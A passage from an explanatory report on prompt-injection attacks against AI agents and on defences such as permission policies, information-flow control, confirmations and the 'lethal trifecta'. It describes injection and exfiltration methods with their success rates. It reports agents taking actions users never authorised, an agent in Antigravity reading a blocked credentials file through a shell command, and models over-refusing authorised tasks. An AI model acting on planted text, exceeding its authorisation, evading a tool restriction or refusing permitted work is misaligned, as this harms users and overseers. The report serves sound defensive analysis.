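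Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, in which agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection. An agent might therefore take an action nobody requested even without planted text, so an experiment would need a control with no attack.

When the request comes from the user, models seem to have little general hesitation about changing things. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. Models correctly stopped in 58.5% of the flawed tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of those that called only for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted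 each other.

GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both AgentAbstain and BrowseSafe++. If the average result holds for them, a general reluctance to change things can't explain their gaps in BrowseSafe++. The gaps would have to come from caution about serious actions when the source of the instruction is doubtful, or from the extra steps that state-changing goals require.

### Caution towards the user's own requests

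Hesitation also hinders users who want the action, as in the runs where Haiku 4.5 declined to delete files for its user. Yang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off with 1,000 sets of related tasks. Each set includes an authorised task that looks risky and a task that looks routine but leads to an unauthorised action. Both tasks come from the user, so the results don't measure resistance to planted text.

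| Model | Completed authorised tasks that look risky | Avoided unauthorised actions that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen rows are the closest thing here to an experiment on refusal training. If the "Uncensored" version is the same model with its refusals trained away, as the name suggests, then refusal training prevented many unauthorised actions but also blocked more than half of the authorised work. A fairly small model scored 90.2%, so most of these tasks are not too hard for it, and GPT-5.5's 28.7% probably reflects caution much more than incompetence.

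The trade-off between completing authorised tasks and avoiding unauthorised actions isn't fixed. Kimi K3 avoided as many unauthorised actions as GPT-5.5 but completed twice as many authorised tasks. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten combinations of model and software, the add-on raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and avoidance of unauthorised actions by 5.4.

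OpenAI's experiments show that training can easily produce too much caution. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these out, the model's average score for following the ranking rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at resistance to attacks would have preferred this version. But its score on tests of unnecessary refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

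Models can be both too cautious and not cautious enough. In DelegationBench, they held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the three human annotators would have acted. They also acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most annotators would not have. More hesitation in all cases would reduce the second error but increase the first.

### Actions that training may have missed

Hesitation protects only against actions that the model has learned to treat as serious, and the published evaluations concentrate on a few of these. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a scenario in which the attacker has one goal, getting the agent to email them private information such as a passport number. The internal test that Guo and colleagues used also includes attempts to send malicious emails. Google's full evaluation of Gemini covers other harms,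 such as financial transactions. If the training attacks have a similar emphasis, a model may learn to be careful with emails and payments but not with calendar edits.

A search whose query contains private data is easy to overlook because searching seems to change nothing. AgentAbstain, for example, counts only tools that change something as critical, so it would not count a search that leaked a passport number. Shi and colleagues would count that search, because their definition covers any call to the attacker's chosen tool that contains the private data. But a definition helps only if the training or testing includes such searches.

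Marking a message as read is a small change that is easy to reverse, which could make a model less hesitant to do it. But it can still make a user miss a contract deadline, as in the competition scenario described earlier. The user may also not notice anything wrong. In the test of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector, the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks.

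The evidence on calendar edits is mixed. When models in DelegationBench judged proposed changes, they almost always declined those the user hadn't requested, such as a calendar edit. But the same models asked the user much less often when they had to act.

Robot arms may be a clearer case of an action that training did not cover. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), agents running on recent OpenAI models controlled physical arms, and none refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run. Injected instructions succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases across five settings. These rates are consistent with 9 or 10 successes out of 11 in each setting, so the differences between settings mean little. The absence of refusals is more striking because some instructions were openly harmful, such as one to write a prohibited slogan.

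Even this doesn't prove that training overlooked physical actions, since the same models might also have followed these instructions in an inbox. A better test would use one model and one inbox and vary only the injected request, from deleting a file to marking a message as read. In a second set of runs, the user would make the same requests.

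## Permissions and confirmations outside the model

Even when a model follows a planted instruction, it can only request a tool call, and other software determines whether the call runs. Tool-level permissions are that software's rules for which calls may run and with which arguments. Many of these rules are checked without a language model, so the wording of a planted email doesn't affect them.

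### From a tool call to a sent email

Suppose an agent is replying to urgent messages, and the model writes a call to send_email with a recipient and a body. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application running the agent is responsible for deciding whether to execute the call.

The application first looks up the tool. It rejects the call if it is in a read-only mode or if the developer left send_email off the agent's list of tools. Otherwise it can check the arguments against a rule, such as a list of allowed recipients or a limit on payments. It can also check where each argument came from, if it has recorded which text outsiders could write. If the rules don't settle the matter, it can pause and ask the user. Then it contacts the mail service, which checks the call against the access scope the user granted the application.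 That scope might cover reading messages and creating drafts but not sending. When a check fails, the model usually gets an error message and can try something else.

Access scopes are crude but hard to get around. Wu and colleagues hijacked all 63 of the real email applications they tested, but the permissions granted to each agent limited what it could do once hijacked. An assistant that can only create drafts won't send anything, even if an email misleads its model. But a scope that allows sending allows every send, including those an attacker requests. Security researchers call an agent hijacked this way a confused deputy, a program that uses its real authority for someone else's purpose.

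A rule about a named tool also misses anything the agent does without that tool. If the agent can run scripts, it can contact a mail server directly, and a rule for send_email will never apply. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by placing the agent in a virtual machine and having a monitor check the file changes and network requests that leave it. A tool call and a script look the same at that boundary. But the monitor sees only a file path or a network destination, so it can't apply a rule that depends on what a tool's arguments mean.

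### A policy for send_email

For example, a policy might have two rules. The recipient must appear in the user's request or be the original sender of the message the agent is answering. Any attachment needs the user's approval. The table shows what the policy does in four situations.

| What the agent tries to send | Policy's decision | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to an address that appears only in the text of a planted email | Blocks it | Yes |
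| A reply to the original sender that includes a planted sentence | Allows it | No |
| A message to a new contact whose address a colleague supplied by email | Blocks it | No |
| A reply to an outsider's "urgent" email that includes another person's message | Allows it | No |

The policy stops the planted recipient only if the software takes the original sender from authenticated data, since anyone can write a false name in an email. The software must also check every recipient separately, or an attacker could blind-copy another recipient on a legitimate reply.

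The planted sentence gets through because neither rule covers the body. A rule that banned outside text from the body would block most useful replies, which have to draw on the message they answer. Costa and colleagues make the same choice in their example of a messaging tool, where the recipient must come from a trusted source but the message may depend on a web search. The gap is serious because planted wording often worked in the tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 described earlier.

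A policy that blocks emails based on where the recipient's address came from can also block legitimate ones. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a draft to the supplier's new account manager, whose address is in yesterday's email from a colleague. That address has the same kind of origin as an attacker's, so the policy would block it too. Asking the user to confirm the address instead would allow the task to continue, but it would interrupt the user.

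In the last row, the attacker is the original sender, so the email satisfies the recipient rule. The attachment rule doesn't help either, because the agent can paste the other message into the body. Blocking this email requires a rule about who may read the information in it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control supplies such a rule by labelling all the data an agent handles. In Costa and colleagues' system, one label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists the people who may read it. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is labelled untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

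The software can then enforce two conditions. A consequential tool call may run only if the decision to make it, and any argument that matters for security, came from trusted data. Data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second condition blocks the last email in the table, because the outsider isn't allowed to read the other person's message.

Applying the first condition directly would stop a lot of legitimate work, because once the agent has read one untrusted email, all its later decisions depend partly on untrusted text. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, keeps such text away from the model that plans the work by storing it in a variable and showing that model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can summarise the text and put the summary in another variable, which the planning model passes to send_email without reading it.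 A planted instruction might still make the summary empty or misleading, but it can't change the recipient.

Costa and colleagues tested policy enforcement outside the model on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, and none succeeded when software enforced the policies. They labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that the labels covered every delivery channel in the test, but a company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

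The share of ordinary tasks completed, with no attack, varied a lot by setting.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks, such as following the instructions in a file, require the agent to read something before it can know what to do. The policies then block most of what it would do next. The basic agent's performance on travel tasks fell only slightly because many of the tools for those tasks may run after the agent has read untrusted text, provided no private data leaves. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, mainly because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of them.

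CaMeL, a defense proposed in 2025, is stricter about planning. A model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside content, and an interpreter runs the program while recording the source of each value. An email can supply a value to a step in the program but can't add a step. This is very effective against planted requests for extra actions, but it also rules out tasks in which the agent has to read outside content to learn what the next step is.

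*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) partly solves the problem of the new contact. Before seeing any outside content, a model reads the user's request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. If the user asks the agent to write to the person Alice recommends in her email, the rule can accept an address from Alice's authenticated messages. Ordinary software then checks that the proposed address appears in one of them. An email that merely claims to be from Alice can't supply the address. But if Alice had forwarded an attacker's text, an address in it would probably pass.

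All of these systems depend on correct records of who wrote what. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw on a real server with live email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. OpenClaw passed messages from other members of a group chat to the model marked as the user's own, and all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against each of five models. If the send_email policy relied on the same marking, it would accept a stranger's address as part of the user's request.

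### Rules written during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls against rules on tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules can change as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the only permitted call is a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a policy-writing model proposes rules for the extra tools. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows send_email, so Progent blocks the call.

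The policy-writing model also reads what the tools return, so planted text could mislead it into proposing a looser rule for send_email. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, which checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the current rules don't. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

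In the main experiments, however, the approver accepted every change, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Even so, only 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 3.9% with Progent and 70.3% without it. Nothing stopped the policy-writing model from adding permissions, so the low rates depended on it seldom proposing harmful ones, which is not guaranteed. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

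### How much work the defences prevent

Hempel and colleagues ran Progent, CaMeL and their own system, Kairos, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attacks, with nobody available to approve blocked actions. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 as the agent | Qwen3.6-35B as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% / 82.7% | 28.3% / 87.0% |
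| Progent | 11.5% / 78.2% | 5.4% / 82.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 38.0% | 0.4% / 40.4% |
| Kairos | 2.7% / 85.1% | 1.3% / 84.6% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another full run in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL's security on this benchmark seems well established, but how many tasks it fails to complete depends on the setup.

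Progent let through far more attacks here than in its developers' own tests. A different policy-writing model may partly explain this, although Shi and colleagues found attack success rates below 5% with every policy-writing model they tried. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used hand-written policies for Progent. No attack succeeded, and the agent still completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of workspace tasks under attack. Writing the policies therefore seems harder than enforcing them.

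Kairos lets agents complete more tasks by postponing doubtful decisions. When its rules don't determine whether to allow a file change or a request, it holds the action back where possible and lets the agent continue as if the action had happened. A second model decides later, when it can see more of the agent's behaviour. When Hempel and colleagues made the system refuse every doubtful action instead, attacks succeeded about as often, but the share of tasks completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The second model reads untrusted text, so attackers can try to mislead it.

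Rewording requests helps attackers less against rules than against detectors. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to revise planted texts over six rounds. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the revisions raised the attack success rate from zero to 28.0% with a detector called PIGuard. The rate reached only 7.7% with Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most for four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points.

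These losses in task completion may be larger for less predictable work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from instead of 20. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defence but only 6.7% with Progent. Attacks on Progent succeeded 1.7% of the time, but an agent that completes so few tasks also gives attackers few opportunities to succeed. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in task completion to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for many tools, and they found severe losses with CaMeL as well.

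ROPE did better on the same benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and attacks against it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Rules that name acceptable sources for a tool call's arguments seem to suit open-ended tasks better than rules that fix the sequence of steps in advance.

### Asking the user

Commercial products usually handle an uncertain tool call by asking the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code as running read-only tool calls automatically and asking before all others. It also lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent as products that ask before consequential actions, such as destructive file operations or running code. According to Kolluri and colleagues, these products use imperfect rules of thumb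 to decide when to ask, so they can interrupt the user needlessly or fail to ask when they should. Because the software triggers these confirmations, they are more dependable than relying on the model to ask.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different designs would need on AgentDojo. They used OpenAI's o3-mini without attacks and included only the tasks the agent completed.

| Design | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approval |
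|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ask only when an information-flow policy fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asking when a policy fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |

Evaluations usually measure the burden of strict policies by comparing a defended agent, which has to give up when the policy blocks it, with an undefended one that may do anything. But if the realistic alternative is an agent that stops to ask the user before every consequential action, information-flow control saves the user work.

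Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, reduced the number of approvals further by telling the model about the policies so that it could plan around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action separately, so a to-do list with ten items needs one question instead of ten. But if the email also contains a planted instruction, the software will treat that as trusted too, so the user needs to answer this one question more carefully than any of the ten.

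Users should also answer more carefully when they are asked less often. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts start to approve them without much thought. They don't measure how often people approve a harmful action, and their experiment assumes that the user would catch every planted request. Progent's main experiments assume instead that the user approves everything, and Hempel and colleagues assume that there is no user to ask. An actual user would catch some planted requests and approve others, and would probably come closer to approving everything after dozens of prompts in a day.

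The LivePI results depend on a similar assumption. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for suspicious text and a check that allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to the user for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. They counted a call sent for review as stopped, so an attack could still succeed if the user approved it. They had also written seven rules for the resources that the benchmark's attacks target, such as wallet credentials, and they don't present the result as evidence of general protection.

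The same defence interrupted very little ordinary work. In a separate set of harmless tasks, it sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. At that rate, users might well read each confirmation request. However, Zhao and colleagues note that their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks, and that protecting more resources could cause more interruptions.

A careless user raises the fourth factor in the product from the first section, the probability that the software permits the call. The invented deletion example set this probability at 0.5, which could describe a user who approves half of the planted deletions. If fatigue raises it to 0.9, the overall success rate goes from about 5% to about 9% with the same model and planted text.

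### When reading sends data out

Reading tools can leak private data, but products often let agents use them without asking the user, on the assumption that reading changes nothing. A web search sends its query to the search company, and fetching a page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site. Any private data in the query or address leaves the user's control, even though no file or account has changed. Costa and colleagues include this risk in their threat model, noting that outsiders may be able to observe the effects of a search on the public web.

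Even loading an image can send data out, because the program that displays an answer may automatically fetch the image from an address in the text. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs disclosed in 2025, used this kind of channel. Dingeto and Leeney recount that a malicious email made the assistant leak a user's data without any action by the user. Requiring confirmation before the assistant sent an email would not have stopped the attack, because the assistant didn't need to send one.

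Several of the defences above leave this gap open. ROPE lets all read-only calls through and isn't designed to stop attacks that use side channels. In its AgentDojo tests, Progent allowed all read-only tools that its developers considered non-sensitive. Kairos checks network requests before they leave, including those that only fetch a page, but it doesn't cover harm done through the text of the agent's answer. Progent and ROPE don't cover misleading answers either.

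Whether anyone outside can see a call is a more useful distinction than whether the call reads or writes. Searching the user's own mailbox reveals nothing new to an attacker, but fetching an address the attacker chose may reveal a lot. The condition R ⊆ S can cover both if the software treats a search company or a website as a recipient. Kolluri and colleagues did something similar for web agents, classing going to an address as consequential and scrolling as harmless. For images and links in the answer, the program that displays it has to provide the protection, for example by refusing to load images from unknown sites.

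Some information would still leak, because Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that the agent passes along directly, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. They accept this leakage because a rule against it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something private.

### Permissions in benchmarks and in products

Permissions can explain a difference in success rates between two target actions only if they block one action more often than the other. Most benchmarks let the agent use every tool it has, so the software permits both actions with probability 1, and this factor cancels in the ratio of their success rates. When forwarding credentials fails more often than substituting a recipient in such a test, the other four factors must explain the difference.

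Some experiments remove restrictions that a product would have. Liao and colleagues approved every confirmation that OpenAI's Operator requested, and one BrowseSafe++ experiment told the agents not to pause for confirmation. These choices help isolate the model's behaviour, but attack success rates may be higher than in a product where users sometimes refuse.

Going by the causes of failure listed earlier, 416 of Wu and colleagues' 480 attempts got past the model's own doubts and refusals. A missing tool, permission or confirmation stopped 19 of those 416 (5%). In AgentRedBench, the OpenAI models had shortened tool lists for some services, which has much the same effect as denying permission to use the missing tools. NemoClaw's extra restrictions did not clearly lower the attack success rates that Wei and colleagues measured, though its scenarios may have differed from OpenClaw's.

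LivePI left its undefended agent with whatever restrictions the OpenClaw installation already had. Its 15 group-chat attacks covered all five of its harmful goals, from disabling the firewall to transferring cryptocurrency, and every one succeeded against every model, so the restrictions blocked none of these actions outright. They therefore can't explain why attacks through email succeeded much less often, at 2% to 20%, unless the software applied different restrictions to requests from different sources.

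Deployed products can differ much more than tests of their models show. Two email assistants could run on the same model, and so get the same test score, but after reading the same planted message, one might send a reply to the attacker while the other leaves a draft for the user to find. Predicting the outcome for a particular product requires knowing which scopes the user granted, which calls run without confirmation and which rules apply to the calls' arguments. In many products, the user can change all three in the settings.

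## Choosing which tools to protect first

A company that first protects the tools where planted requests succeed most often can get the order badly wrong, because the risk also depends on how often attackers try each action and how much harm a success does.

### A calendar edit and a payment

Expected loss takes all three into account:

expected loss = exposure × success rate × harm

Exposure is the number of injection attempts in a given period, and harm is the average damage from one successful attempt. Exposure and the success rate have to cover the same kind of attempt. If a benchmark's rate covers only runs in which the agent read the planted text, exposure should include only planted texts that the agent will read.

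The following figures are invented. The calendar request from the first section succeeds 46% of the time, and each unwanted edit costs the user $20. A request to make a payment succeeds far less often, but each unwanted payment costs the user much more.

| Target action | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar edit | 46% | $20 | $9.20 |
| Payment | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |

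Attackers would have to try calendar edits about eleven times as often as payments for the two to cause equal losses. If attackers tried both equally often, a safeguard that stopped only a tenth of the fraudulent payments would save $10 per attempt, which is more than the company would save by stopping every calendar edit.

Harm is hard to estimate, but a rough figure is often enough to rank the tools. At these success rates, the payment tool ranks first if a fraudulent payment would cost more than $460. A company can probably tell whether the loss would exceed $460, even if it can't tell whether it would be $3,000 or $8,000.

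In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) with five planted requests, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The requests succeeded 57% of the time on average. A request to run a malicious script often succeeded and had severe consequences, so it would be a high priority. Stealing a large amount of data seldom worked, but CAISI still advises taking it seriously because a success would do so much damage.

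### Fifty attempts at 2%

Even a 2% success rate is risky because an attacker can send many emails. If 50 attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The probability passes 50% at the 35th attempt. To keep the probability to 5% over 50 attempts, the company would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.1%.

The expected number of successes in 50 attempts is one, so the expected loss is $5,000 if each fraudulent payment costs $5,000. If the bank freezes the account after the first fraudulent payment, the expected loss is about $3,200, because there is a 64% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Data theft often resembles the second case, since an attacker who already has a file gains little by stealing it again.

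Real attempts are seldom independent. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded.

Attackers may keep finding new ideas, though. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could move to other scenarios when they got stuck, so this doesn't show that attacks on any single scenario would keep succeeding at the same rate.

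### How far to trust a low measured rate

A test may be too small to justify a low estimate. If 100 attempts to trigger a payment all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. Entering zero in the formula would put payments at the bottom of the list, while entering 3.7% would give an expected loss of $185 per attempt and put them at the top.

Attackers can also try something the test didn't include, which is a larger problem. The strongest existing attack that CAISI tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office workspace succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. The model is old, but in BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues found even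 larger increases when they adapted attacks to much newer models.

Defences added to a model have had the same problem. In *New prompt injection papers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

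Attackers can also develop attacks on a different model from the one they target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse.

Some recent results are much better. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides instead of the user whether to allow the coding agent's actions. The testing company Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for such attacks could be up to about 0.5%. It could be up to about 5% if attempts within a scenario always ended the same way, because the test would then have only 72 independent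 results.

Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup steps install a malicious package. A user setting up that project would want the agent to follow those steps, so installing the package would look plausible.

A low attack success rate is useful for choosing between models and lowers the expected loss, but it is a poor reason to leave payments or credentials without protection outside the model.

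### When email is closed but search is open

Protecting a tool can also reduce losses by less than that tool's expected loss, because the attacker may switch to another. Suppose an attacker wants a private file whose theft would cost its owner $5,000. Getting the agent to email the file works 10% of the time, and getting it to put the contents into web searches works 8% of the time. If the company blocks outgoing email, an attacker who would have made one attempt by email can make it through web searches instead, so the expected loss falls only from $500 to $400.

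| What the attacker does | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks for email | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Uses the open route that works best | $500 | $400 | $100 |
| Tries both routes, independently | $860 | $400 | $460 |

A benchmark that replays fixed requests for email measures the case in the top row, so its results show the block saving the full $500. But an attacker who can tell which routes are open switches to search, and the block then saves only $100.

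Against that attacker, blocking search alone would save nothing, because email works better anyway, but blocking both would save $500. A company that assessed each safeguard separately might reject both, even if together they were well worth the cost.

More routes make the problem worse. If the agent can also write to a folder that outsiders can read, and attacks through that folder succeed 6% of the time, blocking both email and search saves only $200. In general, when an attacker picks the best route, the saving equals the harm multiplied by the drop in the highest success rate among the available routes.

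Willison's collection contains several real examples. A researcher got data out of Notion's agent through its search tool, which accepted web addresses as well as ordinary queries. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and even these emails could leak data, because opening one could load outside images. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user typed or a search returned, with an exception for links on pages already fetched. A researcher used those links to extract a user's name, city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed the exception.

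An agent may even get around a restriction on one tool by using another, without being told how. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, planted text contained instructions to collect credentials. The file-reading tool blocked access to the credentials file, so the agent decided on its own to read it with a shell command.

### Rules for combinations of abilities

Because it is hard to list every route, some security rules apply to combinations of abilities instead of single tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through planted text: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, however persuasive the planted text is.

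A single tool may supply more than one of these abilities. A tool that reads a mailbox gives the agent both private data and strangers' text, so adding a web search tool gives it all three. A company that reviewed the two tools separately could easily approve both. One GitHub connector supplied all three by itself, because it could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

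Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI takes this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. Planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

It is also easy to miss a route when blocking an agent's external communication, as the cases from Notion, Microsoft and Anthropic show. Keeping private data away from the agent prevents leaks of that data through every route, including ones nobody has thought of, but it rules out much more of what people want an agent to do.

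Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions other than theft. Until researchers can make agents detect and refuse injections reliably, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

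Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or keep sensitive data away from it, for instance by running it in a test environment. The developer could also let it send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A test environment doesn't help someone who needs to manage a real inbox, so the practical choice is between limiting senders and limiting recipients.

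An agent's properties can sometimes change partway through a task. For example, it could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Opening internal files before browsing would be dangerous, because an attacker could use text planted on a web page to request private data that the agent had already read.

### Objections to the two rules

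The most obvious drawback is reduced usefulness. Many people want an assistant that reads emails from strangers, knows the user's past correspondence and replies on its own, which requires all three properties. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses won't fit, such as background jobs where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

Developers can often restrict an ability instead of removing it, which partly answers this objection. An assistant that can reply only to existing contacts is still useful to someone who mostly writes to the same people, but less useful to a salesperson who answers new enquiries all day. In the tests of permission systems described earlier, the loss in task completion also depended on the work, ranging from slight to severe.

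Another objection is that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison criticised Meta's diagram for labelling as safe the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state. An agent with no private data could still damage a public website. A developer could count the website as a sensitive system, but then nearly every system worth protecting would be sensitive, and the rule would permit very little. Meta describes the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences and says developers should also use ordinary limits on permissions.

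Neither rule prevents misleading answers. Meta classifies misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but a summary that omits a contract deadline could cost a company more than a leaked draft.

Writers also disagree about whether security should tolerate any failures. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. *The Economist*, in an article that Willison criticises, compared AI security to Victorian engineering, in which builders used extra iron because its quality was unreliable. The comparison is weak in one respect, because it leaves out an attacker who deliberately looks for weak points. But a 1% failure rate may be acceptable if each successful attack costs $20 and the user can undo it. Forbidding a useful combination of tools to prevent such a loss would probably cost more than it saved.

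### Matching safeguards to causes

Once a company knows which losses are largest, it can choose the best safeguard for each by looking at which part of the calculation makes that loss large.

| Main cause of the loss | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Many outsiders can write text that the agent reads | Fewer untrusted sources | An attacker uses a trusted person's account |
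| Requests with plausible but harmful details succeed | Limits on arguments | The attacker stays within the limits |
| Nobody can undo the action | Approval before it runs | The user approves it without checking |
| The answer itself does the damage | Checks against sources | The answer leaves something out |

Removing untrusted sources reduces exposure for every target action, including those that nobody has tested. If 80% of planted texts come from unknown senders, keeping messages from those senders away from the agent cuts the expected loss from both calendar edits and payments by 80%, unless attackers switch to another delivery channel.

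However, the company has to find out where its data comes from. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's agent in which the planted text entered the customer records through a public web form, so anyone could add text to records that looked internal.

Limits on a tool's arguments suit actions that the agent has to perform regularly, because a harmful request can look much like a legitimate one. A limit of $200 per payment would reduce the invented expected loss from $100 to $4 per attempt, if the success rate stayed the same. The payment would then rank below the calendar edit, which has an expected loss of $9.20. The company would also need a daily limit, or an attacker could ask for 25 payments of $200.

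Approval is best reserved for a few actions that are hard to reverse. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If users refused planted payments at the same rate, approval would only lower the expected loss from $100 to about $86.

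People may be more careful when their own money is at stake than in a test session, and when prompts are rare than when they are frequent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so an automatic check could stop most of them first and leave people fewer requests to review. A company can avoid relying on review for some actions by making them reversible, such as by having the agent move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.

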